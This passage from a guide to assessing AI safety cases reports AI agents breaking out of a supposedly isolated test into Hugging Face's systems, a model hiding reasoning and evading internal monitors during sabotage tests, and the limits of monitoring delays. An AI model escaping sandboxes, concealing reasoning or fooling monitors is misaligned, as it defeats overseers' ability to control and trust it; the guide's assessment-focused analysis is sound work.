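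Evaluations can also miss faults that are rare but still common enough to occur in deployment, as Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out. OpenAI, for example, simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, a coding agent. If a model did something disastrous in one task in a million, a test of that size would have about a 95% chance of missing it, but ten million tasks in deployment would produce about ten disasters.

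### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked.

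The most obvious assumption to fail was that the isolation would hold. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) alone. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The incident arose from an evaluation, which was neither of these, though it gave hundreds of agents hacking tasks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

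A conventional hazard analysis could have included this case. The guide words used for the shuttle's detector would prompt someone to ask what happens if the test environment is connected when it should be closed, and who would notice. When an applicant describes a system as isolated, an assessor should ask who would notice if it weren't.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), software examines the model's activity and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring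 adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It is much better than no monitoring, but an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in the hour allowed for both steps, so it can't replace the isolation.

### What a model's written reasoning adds

Input attributions are even less useful for agents than for the shuttle's camera. For a language model, they usually explain the probability of the next word. Suppose the depot agent works through 200 steps of about 500 words each and then wrongly closes a report about the radar. Scoring how much every word depended on each earlier word would give about five billion scores. An assessor could score only the word "close", but the highest scores might then go to a sentence the agent had written just before it, in which it had already decided to close the report, rather than to the real cause, which might be a mechanic's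 joke in an email 150 steps earlier.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can show a plan with many steps in words that a person or another model can read. Unlike a heatmap, it can also affect what the model does, because the model takes it as input when producing the next words. If the depot agent writes "the mechanic says this sensor doesn't matter", the assessor has a cause to investigate.

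A model's written reasoning can omit things that affect its action, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. An assessor should therefore distinguish the reasoning's fidelity from its monitorability, which is a narrower property. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's account of monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. Reasoning could pass a monitorability test while misdescribing much of the model's computation.

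OpenAI's documents report a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra compared with earlier models, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* noted. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to the trade site Forkast. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

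However, OpenAI obtained most of the evidence of evasion by instructing the model to evade, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. On a harder task, a model may need to write down its plan. Still, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

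Future model designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses a "looped" network, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word, so it can do more work without writing anything. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed less by its effect on Astra than by the prospect of other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

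An assessor can test fidelity for a suspected cause, much as the orange squares tested attributions. Suppose the assessor gives the depot agent 1,000 fault reports, then the same reports with a planted note saying "the radar supplier says these warnings are harmless". The agent closes 100 reports without the note and 300 with it, and its reasoning mentions the note in 130 of those 300 cases. The note caused about 200 extra closures, so the reasoning left out the cause in at least 70 of them.

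As with attributions, innocent-looking reasoning is reassuring only if the applicant has measured how often the model leaves worrying considerations out of its reasoning. The applicant has to repeat that measurement for each new model.

### Developers' system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. It is the closest thing most general-purpose models have to a public safety file, but it usually focuses on comparing the model with earlier ones. Five of the seven points in OpenAI's overview of Astra make such comparisons. For instance, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' or users' intentions).

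Lee and colleagues explain that such comparisons are common because many AI systems have no agreed right answer to test against. Developers instead argue that a new system is no worse than an existing one, often one that nobody formally certified. The shuttle's maker could likewise report that network 4.2 misses half as many people as 4.1, but an assessor would still need to know whether 4.2 meets R2.

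Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, observes that outsiders also can't confirm that the tests reported in a card used the same system the public uses, or that the published transcripts are complete. She contrasts this with operating systems, where each component now normally has a hash value, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if they change. A similar record for models would let outsiders confirm which system was tested, though it wouldn't show that the tests were good.

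Developers deserve credit for some of what they admit in the cards. A developer that publishes a fall in monitorability has plainly run a test that can produce unfavourable results. But David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, has since resigned and criticised the company's reliance on trial and error. He argues that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

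### Safety cases before training continues

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), York safety researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan find a similar weakness in the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier models. The argument in these cases is mostly that a finished model is safe to release because the developer couldn't find a problem with it. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of its safety case. Feakins and colleagues want frontier developers to include earlier choices in their safety cases, such as changing the training to limit a dangerous capability, or weighing a new architecture's performance against how much harder its reasoning is to read.

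OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Days earlier, the company had paused work on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

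The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, along with the company's procedures and its investigations of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several measures that an assessor could check:

- Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further training.
- Automated graders shouldn't see the chain of thought. If they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it might learn to leave the words out and cheat anyway.
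- Developers should store agent transcripts so that nobody can alter them.
- An alert should be able to pause a run automatically before harm occurs.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Recording such attempts would show how often the system depends on that safeguard.

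The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they leave out both internal and public deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a model's life into separate cases like this, because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at another. OpenAI's November account does cover deployment. It describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company also reports that it now uses safety cases. However, OpenAI conducts the reviews itself and decides whether to proceed.

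By December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing a common standard requiring companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a capability threshold. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the threshold. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

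### What the rules ask of documents and auditors

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for these models. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and calls for a safety framework from each developer and a report on each model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises OpenAI's commitments under the EU rules. OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, and must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. Revising reports after new integrations addresses the problem of tools added later, provided the developer knows about them.

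Under the code, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's power to enforce its rules for these models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU rules and a Californian law, applies only in some cases to models used inside the company, and the Hugging Face incident happened during the company's own tests.

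Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

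Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims they will assess: training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests don't elicit subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The claim about detectable reasoning deserves the most attention because of the results for Astra.

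Apollo's assessors can get access to OpenAI's source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, which is much more than a system card offers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

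The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI safety in September 2026, though several states had passed their own. OpenAI was asking Congress for binding rules on testing, independent assessments and incident reports. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, the company promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted.

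OpenAI wants a federal framework that resembles Illinois SB 315. thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, reports that the company also wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, so a federal law modeled on SB 315 could override it. Under the blueprint, CAISI, a federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block their release. Developers would have to undergo evaluation, but nobody outside the company would make the formal decision that certification requires.

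## Setting conditions and reassessing after changes and incidents

After reviewing the file, an assessor can recommend refusal, approval, or approval with conditions. Conditions make sense when the evidence is good for some circumstances and missing for others, because they can restrict the system to the circumstances the evidence covers. But an authority can also use conditions to avoid refusing a system that nobody has shown to be safe. To prevent this, the authority should state which gap in the evidence each condition covers and what new evidence would justify lifting it.

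### Matching conditions to gaps

The authority should refuse network 4.2, because it misses crouching and fallen people, and no limit on weather or hours would keep the shuttle away from them. Suppose the applicant corrects the labels, trains version 4.3 and completes a new trial of 150,000 encounters without a miss. (All the shuttle's figures in this section are illustrative.) The authority could then approve 4.3 with four conditions.

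| Gap in the evidence | Condition | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial included no encounters after dark | Narrower ODD: service only between sunrise and sunset | A trial after dark |
| Nobody has used the new sensor at the front bumper (R6) with real passengers | Human supervision: an attendant checks the front before the shuttle leaves each stop | 20,000 departures in which the sensor never reports "clear" when the attendant sees someone |
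| The estimate of one pedestrian an hour in the path comes from a two-week count | Limited fleet: two shuttles | A count over a full year |
| People may step out more often once they trust the shuttle | Expiry after two years | New observations of the route |

The attendant can do this job because the shuttle is standing still. At 20 km/h, the shuttle would travel more than 8 metres before an attendant who takes 1.5 seconds to react began braking, so supervision couldn't make up for a weak detector. The operator in the Tempe crash was also there to supervise. An assessor should accept supervision as a condition only if the supervisor has a clear view, enough time and a way to act.

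Limiting the fleet reduces the total harm from an unknown fault but not the risk on each trip. If the true failure rate were 10⁻⁴ an hour, a hundred times the target, two shuttles that each run 3,000 hours a year would fail to brake for someone about 0.6 times a year, and two hundred shuttles would do so about 60 times a year. But a small fleet runs too few hours to confirm the failure rate, so the authority can use it only to check pedestrian counts and find common problems.

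If an approval has an expiry date, the applicant must show that it is still justified, whereas otherwise the authority must find a reason to withdraw it.

### Which evidence survives retraining

Retraining the detector to recognize a new kind of scooter may also change how it responds to people with umbrellas, and the total number of misses can hide this. Suppose version 4.3 misses 100 of 10,000 deliberately difficult encounters and version 4.4 misses 80. If the two versions have only 30 misses in common, 4.4 detects 70 people that 4.3 missed but misses 50 that 4.3 detected. If 35 of those 50 are carrying umbrellas, the engineers have created a new hazard while reducing the total. The assessor should therefore ask for a list of the encounters each version missed.

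After the detector is retrained, evidence remains valid if it would have come out the same with any set of weights. This covers the route survey, the radar's braking tests and the power supply inspection. The applicant has to repeat anything it obtained by running the network. That includes the evidence for R3, even though the radar hasn't changed, because R3 limits how often the radar misses people *whom the detector misses*, and a retrained detector misses different people.

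Systems that keep learning in service make the problem harder. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports that the FAA separates "learned" AI, which engineers train before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts during operation and needs extra oversight. The shuttle's detector is "learned" AI, so the authority can require a decision before each new version goes into service.

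### The FDA's plans for approving changes in advance

If every retraining needs a new application, a manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place to avoid the work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

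1. **Planned modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes with reasons for each. It states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will install the changes, and whether every device will get the same ones.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers.
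3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. It also covers effects on the rest of the device, including hardware.

A table links each change to the methods that will support it, which restores some of the traceability that training removes.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update were only compared with the previous version and allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity, five updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 95% to 90% and every one would pass.

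A change that fails its criteria must not go into service, and the manufacturer must record the failure. If the manufacturer traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it may test again. This is reasonable if a cable came loose, for example, but a manufacturer that keeps finding such causes and retesting will eventually pass by luck. The assessor should therefore ask for the results of every attempt, including abandoned ones.

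The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes a plan doesn't cover. In one, a device sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer can't add that claim under the plan, because the plan includes no method for testing predictions. In another, the plan allows software that analyses skin lesions to be extended to more smartphones with suitable cameras, but using a heat-sensing camera or releasing a version for patients requires a new submission.

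If a manufacturer can't resolve the faults the FDA finds in its plan, the FDA may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. This option is useful to other authorities too, since a good product doesn't prove that its maker can manage changes.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can break medical device law. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

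### Whether the plans work

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* gives a detailed account of a plan in use, for an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version was not worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. This is how a plan should operate, but we can't tell from one example how plans usually operate.

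*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only a minority of the machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had documented plans. It calls for long-term studies that connect regulatory records with results in use. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of safety with and without the plans. The title of a review of authorisations up to December 2025, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, suggests that outcome studies are rare for these devices in general. The case for the plans therefore rests on sound reasoning rather than on evidence that they prevent harm.

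### Recording what happened and why

Investigators need records, and someone has to decide to keep them before an accident happens. Winfield and colleagues present a shortened version, for robots, of the draft IEEE 7001 levels for accident investigators. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What the draft requires | On the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident | Video from the front camera |
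| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to motors and brakes | Pictures, radar distances, button presses and brake commands |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry format, with high-level decisions | "Stop", "slow" and "move off" |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | "Stop: person in path at 7.2 metres" |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A replay of pictures, boxes and braking on a map |

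The hospital vacuum cleaner in the same paper needs only level 3, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By that reasoning the shuttle needs level 4 or 5.

Level 4 means different things for the shuttle's two kinds of software, because the control software can log the rule it applied and the network has no such rule. An applicant could store a heatmap as the network's "reason", but that would put an interpretation into a record that investigators expect to contain facts. The drafters noted that an explanation generated by the system could introduce errors or bias.

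The log should therefore keep what engineers need to work out the reason later, including the original pictures, the exact network version, every box it returned, and the weaker detections that the software discarded. Engineers can then rerun the network on the same pictures and test a suspected cause by changing one thing at a time.

Many recorders save data only after a sudden event such as hard braking, so they may save nothing when the system misses a person. The shuttle could instead keep everything for three days and permanently save the minutes around any complaint, emergency stop, or radar-triggered braking where the detector drew no box. Ten one-megabyte pictures a second take up 36 gigabytes an hour, or about 1.3 terabytes over three 12-hour days. Three days is too short if complaints usually take a week to arrive, because the recordings would already be deleted.

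### Monitoring the shuttle in service

The authority should decide before service starts which events will trigger action. Two shuttles running a combined 6,000 hours a year would meet about 6,000 pedestrians in their path. A detector that just meets R2 would miss an average of 0.12 of them a year. Radar-triggered braking should reveal nearly all such misses, but someone has to check the recordings because the radar also triggers braking for litter bins.

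At that rate, there is an 11% chance of at least one miss in a year and a 0.7% chance of two or more. One miss should therefore prompt an investigation, and two should suspend the service. The suspension has to cover both shuttles, because they use the same weights and probably share the fault.

When the detector misses a child on the kerb, the miss leaves no such trace. Each week, someone who can't see the detector's boxes should mark the people in a random sample of recordings, and the operator should compare those marks with the boxes.

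Monitoring can also give earlier warnings. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* recommends checking for drift, a change in the incoming data or the model's outputs compared with a baseline from training. If the number of boxes per trip falls by 40% in November, fewer people may be walking outside, or the detector may be missing people in poor light. Someone has to look at the recordings to find out which. The paper also notes that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague and often leaves the process to developers and operators.

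### Britain's draft safety principles

British law will require this kind of continuing judgement for self-driving vehicles on public roads. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must apply a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The transport secretary must also assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet against those principles and publish a report every year. These requirements would cover the shuttle only if the business park counts as a public place.

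The draft, published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at the level of a "careful and competent" human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver, and describes it through ten principles. For example, self-driving vehicles should respond to hazards proactively, avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the regulations can cover it better.

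The draft has no numerical target. The department argues that small early deployments will produce too little data, that a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and that collision statistics arrive too late for the first decision. The first argument is strong for a fleet as small as the shuttle's. The department cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, a distance that two shuttles at 20 km/h would take about 760 years to cover.

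Describing behaviour helps an authority judge a single incident. If the shuttle passes a child on the kerb at full speed, an assessor doesn't have to wait for a collision to call that a failure to respond to a hazard. But the principles don't determine how many such failures justify a suspension, so the authority still needs numbers like those for R2.

The principles are not yet in force. The government invited comments until 9 September in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The trade body techUK supports the draft but wants more guidance on how to apply it. It reports that the department will now analyse the responses, Parliament must approve the final statement, and a consultation on the wider rules should follow around the turn of the year.

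### A retrained detector with no night data

A new kind of scooter appears on the business park, and the engineers retrain the detector with 30,000 more pictures, all taken by day. The retrained version, 4.4, misses none of the 150,000 encounters recorded in the previous trial. The operator wants to install it and, with winter coming, to run the shuttle until 8 pm. The street lamps give 15 lux and DI-7 allows anything above 10 lux, so the applicant argues that the new hours are already within the ODD.

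The request combines two changes, and the assessor should separate them. The first is a new network for the same daytime service. The old recordings can count as evidence for the new network only if nobody used them to train or choose version 4.4. Suppose the engineers tried ten versions, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing. If those chances were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one version passed. The old recordings also contain none of the new scooters, so the applicant has to test the network on those separately.

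The second change is service after dark, for which there is no evidence. DI-7 measures brightness, but a lamplit road also has headlights, deep shadows and people who stand out much less from the background. The runway networks also did much worse at night.

| Part of the file | New network, by day | Service after dark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stands | Stands |
| ODD and assumptions | Stand | Reopened: a lux limit isn't enough, and somebody must count pedestrians after dark |
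| Hazard analysis | Add the scooter | Reopened: headlights, shadows, dark clothing |
| Training data | Check the new pictures and labels | 500 people in each of 8 new combinations of surface and distance, or 4,000 sightings |
| R2, detector misses | Repeat on recordings kept from the developers, and add scooters | New trial after dark |
| R3, radar misses | Repeat on the encounters that 4.4 misses | Repeat after dark |
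| Radar and brakes by themselves | Stand | Check the sensors in winter cold |
| Attributions and edited pictures | Repeat | Repeat with night pictures |
| Tests on the shuttle's computer | Repeat | Repeat with the night camera settings |

The applicant might offer 5,000 encounters after dark without a miss and add them to the daytime encounters, for a total of 155,000. That total would hide how limited the night evidence is. The night encounters alone support only a miss rate below 6 in 10,000, which is 30 times the R2 limit. If a fifth of all encounters happened after dark, the overall miss rate could still be six times the R2 limit.

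A plan like the FDA's could have covered the daytime retraining, with its tests and pass criteria agreed in advance, but couldn't reasonably have covered the longer hours, because they change where and when the system works. The authority can approve version 4.4 for daytime service once the applicant has repeated the tests in the middle column. After dark, a person should drive the shuttle while the detector runs without controlling the brakes, so that the applicant can collect the missing pictures and encounters without relying on the detector to protect anyone.
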